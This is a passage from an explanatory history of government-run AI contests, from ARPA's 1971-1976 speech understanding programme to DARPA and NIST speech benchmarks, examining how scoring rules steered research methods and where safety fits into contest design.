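# How government-run AI competitions shaped research methods and the place of safety

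## What a government AI contest is and how it could steer research

In a government AI contest, a public agency sets one task for several research teams and compares their results. Some contests pay the winner, while teams enter those without a prize because they hold a research contract or want a published score. Since 1971 agencies, mostly American ones, have run contests in speech recognition, handwriting, face recognition, driving, forecasting, air combat and software security. Since 2023 they have also tested general-purpose AI models.

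In each contest, the sponsor decided what counted as success. A field's research paradigm is the family of methods it normally uses, such as hand-written rules, statistical models or deep learning. A contest steers the field if it leads researchers to adopt methods they would otherwise have adopted later or not at all. The sponsor's choices also determine whether a team gains anything by making its system safe. Safety means avoiding harm to people, to property or to the legitimate control of the system. A car that hits a pedestrian and a program that obeys an intruder are both unsafe, but in such different ways that the word is of little use unless someone specifies the harm.

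### The sponsors

The US Secretary of Defense founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958. It began with space technology, missile defence and solid propellants, according to the agency's *ARPA is born*. It became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972 and, according to its timeline, went back to the old name between 1993 and 1996. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which dates from 2007, does a similar job for the American intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, it pays for risky research and hands the results to those agencies to use.

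The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurements and standards and has tested AI systems for decades. It also houses the government's centre for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre changed its name in 2026 to include "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, including voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's other AI work is in its Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security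 Institute.

Most of the documented cases are American, so what they teach may not carry over to countries that fund research differently.

### The parts of a contest

A contest needs a task, data and a score. Douglas Reynolds, of the National Security Agency and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gave roughly that list at a 2021 meeting, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*. The sponsor adds rules, money and some arrangement for publishing the methods.

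A contest task is the sponsor's problem reduced to something a machine can attempt. According to the *Datasets* chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the makers of benchmarks have an outsized role in setting a field's agenda. A benchmark is a fixed dataset and metric that researchers keep using to compare methods. The choice of tasks affects which models rank highest. Difficulty also matters, because researchers have no reason to invent new techniques for a task that existing ones can do, and a task that looks hopeless discourages them from trying.

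Data can matter as much as the task. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, re-ran a character-reading method in the 1960s. Its inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, but on the Bell Labs samples it was 19.6% accurate.

A contest's rules specify what teams may use (computing power, outside data, human help) and who runs the test. NIST's formats range from an honour system to one in which teams deliver finished software for the agency to run.

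Governments fund these contests through contracts and grants, which pay for work, or through prizes, which pay for results. DARPA needed permission from Congress to offer cash prizes, according to Defense Media Network. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* notes that prizes may reach a wider set of people and encourage risk, but also give competitors a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. Contracts give the sponsor more control. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) reports that Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said his agency decided every six months whether to continue funding a contract and spent a quarter of its budget on testing. Teams reviewed this way have a strong reason to improve whatever score the testers measure.

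Other researchers can copy a winning method only if it is published. IARPA tells its programme managers to publish peer-reviewed results and data as far as possible. Sponsors can also stop publishing. ABC News reported in November 2026 that NIST's AI centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the centre released draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

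### How the score picks the winner

An invented example shows how much can depend on the scoring method alone. A forest service wants software that raises an alarm when a watchtower photograph shows smoke. It tests every entry on the same 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show smoke. One team's program follows rules written by hand (smoke is grey, rising and blurred at the edges) and raises the alarm readily. Another team's program is a neural network, which adjusts its internal numbers to fit labelled examples, and it rarely raises the alarm. A third program, submitted as a joke, never raises it.

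| Entry | Fires caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Weighted errors (missed fire = 20, false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 48 | 60 | 93.8% | 100 |
| Neural network | 35 | 5 | 98.0% | 305 |
| Never raises the alarm | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 1,000 |

The network ranks first on accuracy, and the hand-written rules rank last, behind a program that does nothing. If the same programs are instead ranked on the same photographs by weighted errors, where the lowest total wins, the rules come first by a wide margin.

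If a missed fire adds $w$ penalty points and a false alarm adds one, the rules total $2w + 60$ and the network totals $15w + 5$. The totals are equal at $w = 55/13$, or about 4.2, and above that, the rules do better. Suppose a forest service considers one missed fire worse than five false alarms but scores by plain accuracy because everyone does. It will name the network the winner even though it would prefer the rules, and next year's entrants will have good reason to copy the network.

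Something like this happened to Netflix, which ran a private contest from 2006 to 2009 for the most accurate predictions of its customers' film ratings. The company never put the winning system into service. Orr and Kang explain that the system was too complex for the extra accuracy to justify the engineering, and that the score didn't account for complexity. Panellists at the workshop that NIST summarised advised against relying on any single metric. Using several helps, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them, or else do without a single winner.

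### Testing on unseen data

A program can do well on its training examples by storing them. Organisers therefore use a held-out test, made up of data the teams have not seen, to check that a system works beyond those examples. NIST still uses the government's own test data. In July 2026 it announced an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The opening phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

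Many contests also keep a leaderboard, a public ranking of entries by score. Each score a team gets back tells it a little about the hidden data, and after enough attempts its entry may fit that data closely without being any better at the task. One remedy is to split the hidden data, using part for the running ranking and the rest only once, at the end, to pick the winner. The computer scientists Blum and Hardt proposed another, the Ladder, in which the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it still shows the previous best, so a team learns very little from small lucky gains.

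In practice the leak seems to do less damage than feared. *Datasets* describes an experiment in which Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images for two popular image benchmarks, following the original collection methods as closely as possible. Every model scored lower on the new images, and the drop equaled about five years of progress. But the models that had led on the old images mostly led on the new ones.

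The researchers attributed the drop to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later used on. Their shift was slight and unintended. A smoke detector trained on summer photographs would face a much larger one in November fog. Robustness is how well a system keeps working under such shifts, or against someone who picks inputs to defeat it. A held-out test of more summer photographs measures neither kind of robustness. To measure them, the sponsor has to photograph fog or hire an attacker. At the NIST workshop, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto pointed out that an attacker looks for the worst case, whereas an ordinary score is an average.

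Interpretability is how far people can tell why a system produced a given output. Hand-written smoke rules are easy to interpret because an engineer can look up which rule set off the alarm. The network computes its answer from a mass of numbers with no obvious meaning. Interpretability is hard to score because explanations seldom have an answer key. Bill Scherlis of DARPA warned the same workshop that explanations in plain language can give an appearance of robustness that may not be valid. If judges reward explanations that sound convincing, teams will produce them whether or not they are accurate.

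### Four places for safety

A contest can score a safety property, penalise entries that lack it, require it for entry, or leave it out of the rules. One such property is the ability to detect fires in fog, since an unnoticed fire can harm the people and houses in its path.

- **Scored.** The service adds 200 foggy photographs to the test and counts them towards the total. Every improvement in fog earns something, but a team can also make up for poor results in fog with excellent ones in sunshine.
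- **Penalised.** An entry loses 50 points if it misses a large fire in fog. Teams will work to avoid the loss, and once they expect to avoid it they have nothing further to gain. If the penalty is small, some will accept it as the price of doing well elsewhere.
- **Required for entry.** A program must catch nine foggy fires out of ten in a qualifying round before it may compete. Sunshine results can't buy a way round this, but a team that has reached nine has no reason to try for ten.
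- **Absent.** There are no foggy photographs and no rule about fog. Any week a team spends on fog is a week lost from what counts.

The distinction between scoring and penalising is not always clear. Taking 20 points off for each missed fire has the same effect as awarding 20 for each one caught. The distinction matters for rare failures such as collisions, because most entries have none and so cannot raise their score by reducing them.

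Leaving a hazard out of a contest does not always make the resulting systems worse at handling it. *Datasets* cites evidence that, across many kinds of distribution shift, the models that do best on familiar data also tend to do best on unfamiliar data. A contest that leaves out fog may therefore still happen to produce a detector that works well in fog. This evidence is much less reassuring when the danger comes from a deliberate attacker. A contest can also address some harms and not others, for instance by requiring an off switch from every entrant but leaving out fog.

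Specialists disagree on how much weight properties such as robustness should get. When a panel at the NIST workshop discussed whether benchmarks should put robustness above performance, some members thought it should depend on the risks of the particular system.

### Why steering is hard to prove

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the common task method (research organised around shared data, an agreed score and a neutral tester) the norm in AI, and that this fostered the shift from symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and logic, to machine learning. This may well be right, but it is hard to show because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the contests. Emre Kiciman of Microsoft Research told the NIST workshop that, in general, knowing what an action caused requires comparing what happened with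 what would have happened otherwise, and only the first can be observed. Over the same decades, computers became faster and digital data accumulated, and either could have pushed researchers towards learning from data without an agency's help.

New research methods may even have led to the spread of benchmarks, rather than the reverse. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with researchers in language processing. Some of them thought benchmarks spread because the field was taking in many methods from machine learning and statistics. Others thought it was because the field had outgrown the personal networks through which people used to judge one another's work. According to the interviews, DARPA did have one clear way to steer research, because it came to make metrics a key condition of its funding.

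*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses work by Koch and Peterson, who describe a subtler way of steering research. Narrow accuracy scores suit deep learning because more data and computing power reliably raise them, and a researcher who needs a record score to publish does best by improving a method that already works. Koch and Peterson think this is partly why several rival approaches faded so quickly from around 2014. But those approaches would also have faded if deep learning were just better at the things people wanted done.

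In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without academic benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the field might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning, and might still not have done so. This is only an informed guess, though he lived through the change.

Three checks can narrow the guessing. Did the winning method exist before the contest? Did the rules favour it? What did researchers do afterwards?

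A contest cannot have produced a method that is older than the contest, but it may have built the method's reputation and sped up its adoption. Matrix factorisation predicts a film rating by describing each viewer and each film with a short list of numbers and combining the two lists. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendation by 1998, but according to *Datasets*, only the Netflix contest made clear that the method outperformed the usual approach of looking for similar viewers or films.

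Rules can favour a method through the score, as with the smoke detectors, or through the data, the time limit or the permitted hardware. *Datasets* speculates that knowledge of film might have been essential in the Netflix contest if the company had asked for explanations, or had emphasised viewers with few past ratings. Favouring a method can be reasonable, because the sponsor may want what that method is good at. But if the winning method would have won under any sensible score, the contest seems to have revealed its strengths more than it steered research towards it, and the field would probably have adopted it anyway, perhaps later.

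What researchers did after a contest is the most useful evidence of its influence, but also the easiest to misread. Teams funded by an agency will naturally work on whatever the agency scores. The evidence is stronger if researchers without a contract adopt the method, losing teams switch to it, and the change outlasts the funding. If papers on the method were already multiplying before the contest, further growth proves little. The most persuasive case would be a little-used method that the contest's rules favoured and that researchers the sponsor never paid then quickly adopted. Even then, the adoption could have another cause, such as a cheaper computer that came on the market in the same year.

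## The ARPA speech contest of 1971 to 1976

ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme paid several groups to build computers that could understand spoken sentences, and compared the results in September 1976. Lawrence Roberts, who directed the agency's computing office, started the programme. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone, and went ahead even though John Pierce of Bell Labs, who chaired an advisory committee, thought it was impossible.

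According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Bill Woods, of the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), told the workshop that the agency had also wanted a system that could handle noisy input and answer in real time, all within three years. The specialists it consulted talked for a couple of days and said they couldn't do it, but they thought a reduced version had a good chance in five years.

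### What the specification asked for

The study group, chaired by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, set the performance goals in 1971. By 1976, a system had to accept connected speech, in which people don't pause between words, from many cooperative speakers of the General American dialect. It had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and keep semantic errors below 10%. The group allowed a quiet room, a good microphone, slight tuning to each speaker, and "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task".

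The contest also limited computing time to a few times the length of the speech itself, on a machine that executed 100 million instructions per second. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, put this at about 300 million instructions per second of speech, so a three-second question could take about nine seconds to process. Roberts committed 3 million dollars a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

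A semantic error is a mistake that changes what the computer does. Carnegie Mellon's systems answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, and an interpretation counted as correct if it led to the same database query as a perfect transcript. Mistaking "a" for "the" is therefore usually not a semantic error. Late in 1976, one of the systems, Hearsay-II, got at least one word wrong in 19% of its test sentences but got the meaning wrong in only 9%.

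Scoring by meaning fitted the theory behind the programme. Woods described early experiments in which people tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They were wrong about 25% of the time, even though they could name several possibilities. When the experimenters gave them a computer that looked up words matching a partial description, and let them consider what the sentence might mean, they identified 96% of the words. Nearly all the remaining errors were confusions of "a" with "the". The sound alone was ambiguous, so a machine would also need grammar and meaning, but the teams disagreed about how to include them.

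### Three designs from Carnegie Mellon

Hearsay-II divided the work among independent programs called knowledge sources, each handling one kind of knowledge, such as syllables, words or grammar. They communicated only through a shared store called the blackboard, where each could post guesses and read the others'. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues trace how the system processed one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One program cut the 2.25 seconds of sound into segments and rated each against 98 sound labels. Another grouped the segments into likely syllables. A third looked up words containing those syllables and typically posted about 50 of the 1,011 words for each position. Other programs joined words into sequences, checked them against the grammar, predicted which words could come next and compared the predictions with the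 sound. At every step, a scheduler chose which program to run, giving priority to the most promising guesses.

The scheduler worked from initial guesses that included only about three-quarters of the words spoken. Even so, in one experiment it cut errors from 48% to 29% and more than halved the processing time, compared with running the programs in no particular order. But to save time it had to abandon some guesses early, and sometimes it abandoned the right one.

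James Baker, a doctoral student, avoided separate programs altogether. His system, Dragon, dates from 1974 and used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the audible result of a sequence of states that nobody can observe. A state might be one sound in one word. The model contains two sets of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance that one state follows another, and output probabilities give the chance that a state produces a particular acoustic measurement. For states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and measurements $o_1, \dots, o_T$, the model multiplies them together:

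$$P(o, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\, P(o_t \mid s_t)$$

(At $t=1$ the first factor is just the chance of starting in that state.) The recogniser looks for the state sequence that makes this product largest. It doesn't have to try every sequence, because the best route to a state must extend the best route to one of the states before it. So the program stores one score per state, $\delta_t(j)$, and updates it at each moment:

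$$\delta_t(j) = \max_i \left[ \delta_{t-1}(i)\, P(j \mid i) \right] P(o_t \mid j)$$

Dragon searched all the paths in its network this way, so it was guaranteed to find the best one. Over a range of tasks it got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I, but Reddy reports that it was roughly five to ten times slower.

Bruce Lowerre's *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976) describes how Harpy came out of a systematic comparison of Hearsay-I and Dragon. Lowerre kept Dragon's idea of a single network but dropped its transition probabilities and searched only a few of the best paths. A compiler built the network in advance from the grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and rules for how sounds change where words meet. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13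 hours to compile.

### Beam search by hand

Harpy narrowed its search with a method called beam search. After each piece of sound, the program dropped every path whose score was worse than the best by more than a set margin. Harpy's nodes were individual sounds, but an invented example with whole words is easier to follow.

Suppose a user says "show all files". The network allows four sentences: "show all files", "show old files", "slow down" and "sort names". The program penalizes each word according to how badly it matches the sound and adds up the penalties along each path. The margin is 4 points.

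| Step | Path | Penalty for the new word | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | 2 | 2 | Kept (best) |
| 1 | show | 3 | 3 | Kept |
| 1 | sort | 9 | 9 | Dropped, 7 behind |
| 2 | slow down | 8 | 10 | Dropped, 6 behind |
| 2 | show all | 1 | 4 | Kept (best) |
| 2 | show old | 3 | 6 | Kept |
| 3 | show all files | 2 | 6 | Answer |
| 3 | show old files | 2 | 8 | Dropped, worse route to the same node |

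A program that kept only the best-scoring candidate after the first word would have ended up with "slow down". The beam kept "show" as a candidate until the next word decided between them, and the program never had to compare "names" with anything. With a margin of less than 1 point, it would have dropped the right answer at the first step. Lowerre's group tuned the margin by trial and error, and Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

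The same example shows the effect of the word probabilities that Lowerre removed. Suppose the penalties are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, the three opening words are equally common, and people say "old" after "show" nine times in ten. Dragon's method would add $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$ for "old" and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ for "all", bringing the totals to 8.1 for "show old files" and 8.3 for "show all files". The answer would change to "show old files", which is wrong in this case, though accurate probabilities should help over many sentences. Harpy's network specified which words could follow "show" but not how often they did.

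### The results of September 1976

The final comparison included four systems: Harpy and Hearsay-II from Carnegie Mellon, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") from BBN, and one from the System Development Corporation (SDC). Dragon was not among them. SDC and the Stanford Research Institute had also worked on a joint system but never tested it. Erman and colleagues reproduce the scores below. The fourth column gives the branching factor, roughly the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point.

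| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy got every word right in 91% of its sentences, which were spoken by three men and two women, and it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing. It was the only system that clearly met the specification. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reached the same conclusion in a critical review of the programme in 1977.

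The other rankings are much less certain. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate comes from getting two of 22 sentences wrong, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. Reddy reports 16% for Hearsay-II on about 100 sentences with the same simple grammar. Harpy's 5% is based on 184 sentences, so even a pessimistic estimate of its error rate is under the limit.

The HWIM and SDC systems had harder tasks. HWIM answered questions about travel planning, and its grammar allowed, on average, about six times as many words at each point as Harpy's. If each grammar always allowed exactly its average number, HWIM's would permit about 260,000 times as many seven-word sentences as Harpy's. Carnegie Mellon also tuned its two systems with training sentences from each speaker, whereas BBN and SDC used none. Only the two Carnegie Mellon systems had the same task and test data, so this was hardly a contest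 by the standards of the common task method, which uses shared data and a neutral tester.

### How the rules favoured Harpy

The specification permitted an artificial grammar and gave no extra credit for a freer one, so a team could narrow its language to reduce errors without losing credit. The reduction could be large, since Hearsay-II's semantic error nearly tripled when the branching factor rose from 33 to 46.

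Harpy depended on a narrow language more than its rivals did, because its compiler had to write out the whole language in advance as a network, which grew very large as the language became more complex. Hearsay-II's designers had wanted a system that could still respond sensibly when a sentence broke the expected grammar, but the 1971 rules gave no credit for this.

The computing limit also helped Harpy, because it covered the work done on each second of speech but not the 13 hours of compiling beforehand. It also seems to have ruled out Dragon's exhaustive search at this scale. If matching nodes took most of Harpy's effort, then matching all of them instead of 3% would have taken around 900 million instructions per second of speech, three times the limit. This rough calculation suggests that the rules gave Lowerre a strong reason to prune.

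Erman and colleagues, who built the losing system, Hearsay-II, give three reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. Harpy was efficient enough to keep unpromising paths open for longer, it had better rules for the sounds where words meet, and its builders had tested and tuned it far more. Only the first is an advantage of Harpy's design. Hearsay-II could have used the same word-boundary rules, and its builders had rearranged its programs very late in the project, leaving less time to test and tune it.

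### Did statistical methods win?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, uses this contest as evidence that general methods backed by computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. He says that methods that used special knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to newer, more statistical methods, which were based on hidden Markov models and did much more computation.

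Harpy, the winner, does not fit this description well. Lowerre wrote that it represented knowledge as a network "without the a-priori transition probabilities", and Reddy said in 1977 that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model. Harpy did no more computation than its rivals, and in the final test it used about a third as much as Hearsay-II. It also contained a lot of human knowledge, including a hand-written grammar and rules for word boundaries. Its competitors attributed its win partly to the quality of those rules. Reddy called the project one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

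Some evidence supports Sutton's side. Harpy inherited Dragon's uniform network and its habit of delaying decisions. Its acoustic scores were estimates of probability, and it learned its sound templates from recordings. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups Dragon, Harpy and the later Sphinx systems together as hidden Markov processes. Baker and Reddy had both seen the work first-hand, though Reddy had separated Harpy from the Markov approach in 1977. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Harpy counts as a Markov model if any best-path search through a network of hidden states qualifies, but not if the transition probabilities must be learned.

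The contest showed that, on a small artificial language, one uniform search through precompiled knowledge beat a collection of cooperating programs. That is a narrower conclusion than Sutton's lesson. He may be right that statistics came to dominate language processing over the following decades, but this contest did not settle it.

The contest's scoring also probably did little to bring about the later rise of hidden Markov models. The National Research Council credits L. E. Baum and J. A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses with introducing the theory, which they published in 1967, four years before the contest began. ARPA's money did help, since James Baker and his wife Janet moved to Carnegie Mellon for the speech experts and computers that their previous university lacked. In 1975, before the final test, they left for IBM, which continued statistical speech research after the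 programme ended. IBM's project had avoided strongly restricted grammars from the start, so it is unlikely to have copied Harpy.

Beam search is the better example of the contest steering research methods. Harpy introduced it under rules that rewarded speed, and Huang and colleagues say it remained the field's most widely used search technique for decades. The blackboard design lost the contest but spread to other uses, including image understanding and protein crystal analysis.

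### What the specification left out

The test left out most of the difficulties that a robust speech system would have to handle. The study group had excluded noisy input, telephone lines and regional dialects to make the task feasible. Speakers could first supply training sentences, and no system had to handle free speech, in which people hesitate, restart and use words outside the list. Carnegie Mellon went a little beyond the rules on noise by testing its systems in a computer terminal room, though with a microphone close to the speaker's mouth.

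Harpy's builders did measure how new speakers and telephone lines affected its accuracy, but on a much easier task, recognizing strings of spoken digits. The error rate was 2% with templates tuned to the speaker. It rose to 7% with general templates and 20 speakers, ten of them new to the system, and to as much as 11% over the telephone. These results did not count toward the 1971 goals.

The specification also left out safety. The relevant harm would have been a machine acting on a misheard command. In a library search, such an error produces the wrong list of articles, so it was reasonable to count every semantic error equally. But in December 1977, at a symposium on voice control, the acting head of NASA's Ames Research Center described speech recognition as a way to reduce pilots' workload, and in a cockpit some errors are far worse than others. The contest gave no credit for asking the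 speaker to repeat a doubtful command, although its unscored request for "graceful interaction" could be read to include this. It also gave no credit for interpretability, although Hearsay-II kept links showing which guesses had led to which.

### Why the funding ended

ARPA did not pay for the second five years. The National Research Council describes a dispute over the tests, whose details nobody had fully worked out at the start. Some researchers and some ARPA managers believed the programme had failed. J. C. R. Licklider, a former head of ARPA's computing office, thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

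The timing suggests that the scores were not decisive. In November 1975, ten months before the final comparison, Major David Carlstrom of ARPA told the workshop that money was very tight and treated it as a fact that the programme would end in another year. ARPA could still have funded a successor, and a more impressive machine might have led it to do so, but the programme was in trouble before Harpy met the target.

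Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a different account. He describes a funding winter from 1975 to 1986, with no American research money for speech recognition, which he attributes to Pierce's attacks on the field. He also tells of an official who barked at a speech-driven chess program. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-I did take chess moves by voice, and the story makes a fair technical point. Harpy, for example, searched for the permitted sentence that best matched its input, so it would match even a bark to some sentence. But one embarrassing demonstration is a weak explanation for the end of a 15-million-dollar programme, and the story better illustrates Licklider's complaint.

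Liberman's dates are too broad if they refer to all government funding. The ARPA contracts ran through 1976. NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977) records Navy organiser Mike Curran as saying that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice technology and that total spending by government and industry was rising, but that the money was moving away from basic research towards engineering. ARPA's large programme of basic research on connected speech did end. The National Research Council dates its return to 1984, two years earlier than Liberman does, and this time the agency and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

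## DARPA and NIST speech and language tests after 1986

When DARPA began funding speech research again in the mid-1980s, its managers had to answer John Pierce's criticisms of the field. In 1966 Pierce's committee had written a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academy of Sciences. Three years later he sent a much harsher letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor". He wanted research from which "simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes the letter in its history of how AI researchers came to organise their work around tests.

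Pierce's criticism of the funders also had some merit. Koch and Peterson cite a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's big computing programme of the 1980s. The programme's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they paid for, so they watched the speakers at review meetings for "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

### Wayne's reform

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed that teams compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had never heard. The winner would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, chose the test sentences and wrote the procedures. This approach was called the common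 task method. Researchers who disliked it called the tests bake-offs.

Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls Wayne's emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and argues that nobody in America could have got any other sort of speech programme funded at the time. In a talk to the AAAS, a scientific association, Mark Liberman (2011) similarly said the tests began as insurance against fraud but turned out to be an extraordinarily good way for researchers to communicate. He added that their most important effect may have been to make it easier for newcomers to join. One of his colleagues, however, complained that the testing was "like being in first grade again".

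### The test of March 1987

Only Carnegie Mellon and BBN took part in the first test. The task was Resource Management, in which people read out questions for a naval database, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN wrote 2,200 sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. Pallett (1987) describes in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* how he picked 100 recordings for systems that had to understand any speaker and another 100 for systems trained on one speaker's voice.

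This was still not a neutral test. Each group processed the sentences at its own site, chose its own grammar and amount of training material, and could use its own scoring software. The test recordings were new to both groups, but Pallett had drawn the sentences from a list of 2,200 that both groups had. He notes that some of the grammars had been fitted to that full list, including the test sentences.

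Visitors also tested the systems live, reading 30 sentences each into them. In half an hour the machines recognised three to five of the sentences, and the staff processed the rest later. Unlike the 1976 contest, this one set no limit on computing, so methods that needed a lot of it were no longer at a disadvantage. The teams only had to report how long their systems took.

According to Koch and Peterson, Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules and BBN a hidden Markov model, and to everyone's surprise the Markov model came out slightly ahead. That result is weak evidence on its own. The larger of the two test sets contained only 836 words, so if both systems got about a tenth of them wrong, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The groups also may not have done the same task. BBN's system in the live test adapted to each speaker, and if Carnegie Mellon's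 did not, BBN had the easier job. The following year, five more teams joined, and the hidden Markov model beat the rules decisively.

### Word error rate

The score that came to dominate these tests is the word error rate. A person first writes down what the speaker said. A program then lines up the recogniser's output with this transcript and counts the substitutions $S$ (a wrong word), the deletions $D$ (a missing word) and the insertions $I$ (an extra word). With $N$ words in the transcript,

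$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Two sentences can usually be lined up in many ways, and the program has to find the way with the fewest errors. It works through the words in order. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th word of the transcript and $h_j$ the $j$-th word of the output, the smallest number of errors up to that point is

$$d(i,j) = \min\big\{\, d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1) + [r_i \neq h_j] \,\big\}$$

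The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a pairing of the two words, where the bracket is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Take an invented order in the style of the naval task:

| Spoken | do | not | send | the | tanker | to | the | – | gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | do | – | send | a | tanker | to | the | old | gulf |
| Error | | deletion | | substitution | | | | insertion | |

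Three errors against eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5%. (Insertions can push the rate above 100%.) In March 1987 the teams had to report only the percentage of words they got right, which here is 75%, and could leave out word-level insertions. A system that added stray words would have looked better than it was. The word error rate prevents this by counting insertions as errors.

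Comparing scores also required common rules for what counted as a word. Pallett's guidelines treated "Hong Kong" as one word and "Bering Strait" as two, and did not penalize teams for capitalization or punctuation.

Unlike the semantic error rate of 1976, word error rate ignores meaning. If a speaker says "do not send the tanker to the gulf" and the recogniser outputs "do send the tanker to the gulf", it has made one error in eight words, or 12.5%, and reversed the command. If it outputs "do not send a tanker to a gulf", it has made two errors, or 25%, and done no harm. A naval officer would prefer the second system, but it would rank lower. Word error rate is easier to compute, though, because a semantic score needs a working database behind every recogniser. A word score needs only one transcript, which a computer can use to mark any number of systems repeatedly.

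### From naval queries to telephone calls

DARPA tested systems often because the tests were easy to mark. It held five tests on the Resource Management task between March 1987 and October 1989. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reports that the error rate on that task fell from roughly 20% early on to 3.6% about four years later.

By then the task was no longer useful. In *CSR Corpus Development*, Doddington criticizes it for using artificial language, having speakers read aloud, and avoiding the question of what a sentence meant. DARPA's next task was the Air Travel Information System, in which people made up questions about flights in their own words. It suited the researchers in every respect except cost, because someone had to transcribe every hesitation and false start by hand. Doddington says this method could not produce enough data for further progress.

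DARPA continued the flight-query tests but also returned to read speech. In the early 1990s speakers read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, for which researchers already had 50 million words of text. The recordings needed almost no transcription, because the prompt served as the transcript unless the reader made a mistake. The planners decided to train the systems mostly on read speech and use spontaneous speech mostly for testing. Error rates on read newspaper text in quiet rooms fell below 10%, even with vocabularies of 65,000 words.

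Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on set topics such as credit cards, was far harder. A recogniser that did as well as any on the *Wall Street Journal* got about 67% of the words wrong, and by 1996 the best systems had reduced this to around 40%. Part of the difficulty came from the way people speak in conversation. In an experiment by Mitch Weintraub, described by Lippmann, people held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The words were the same, but the machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading. The tests then moved to broadcast news, where the best word error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998).

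### Why the tests suited statistics

A statistical recogniser of this period chose the word sequence $W$ that gave the highest value of

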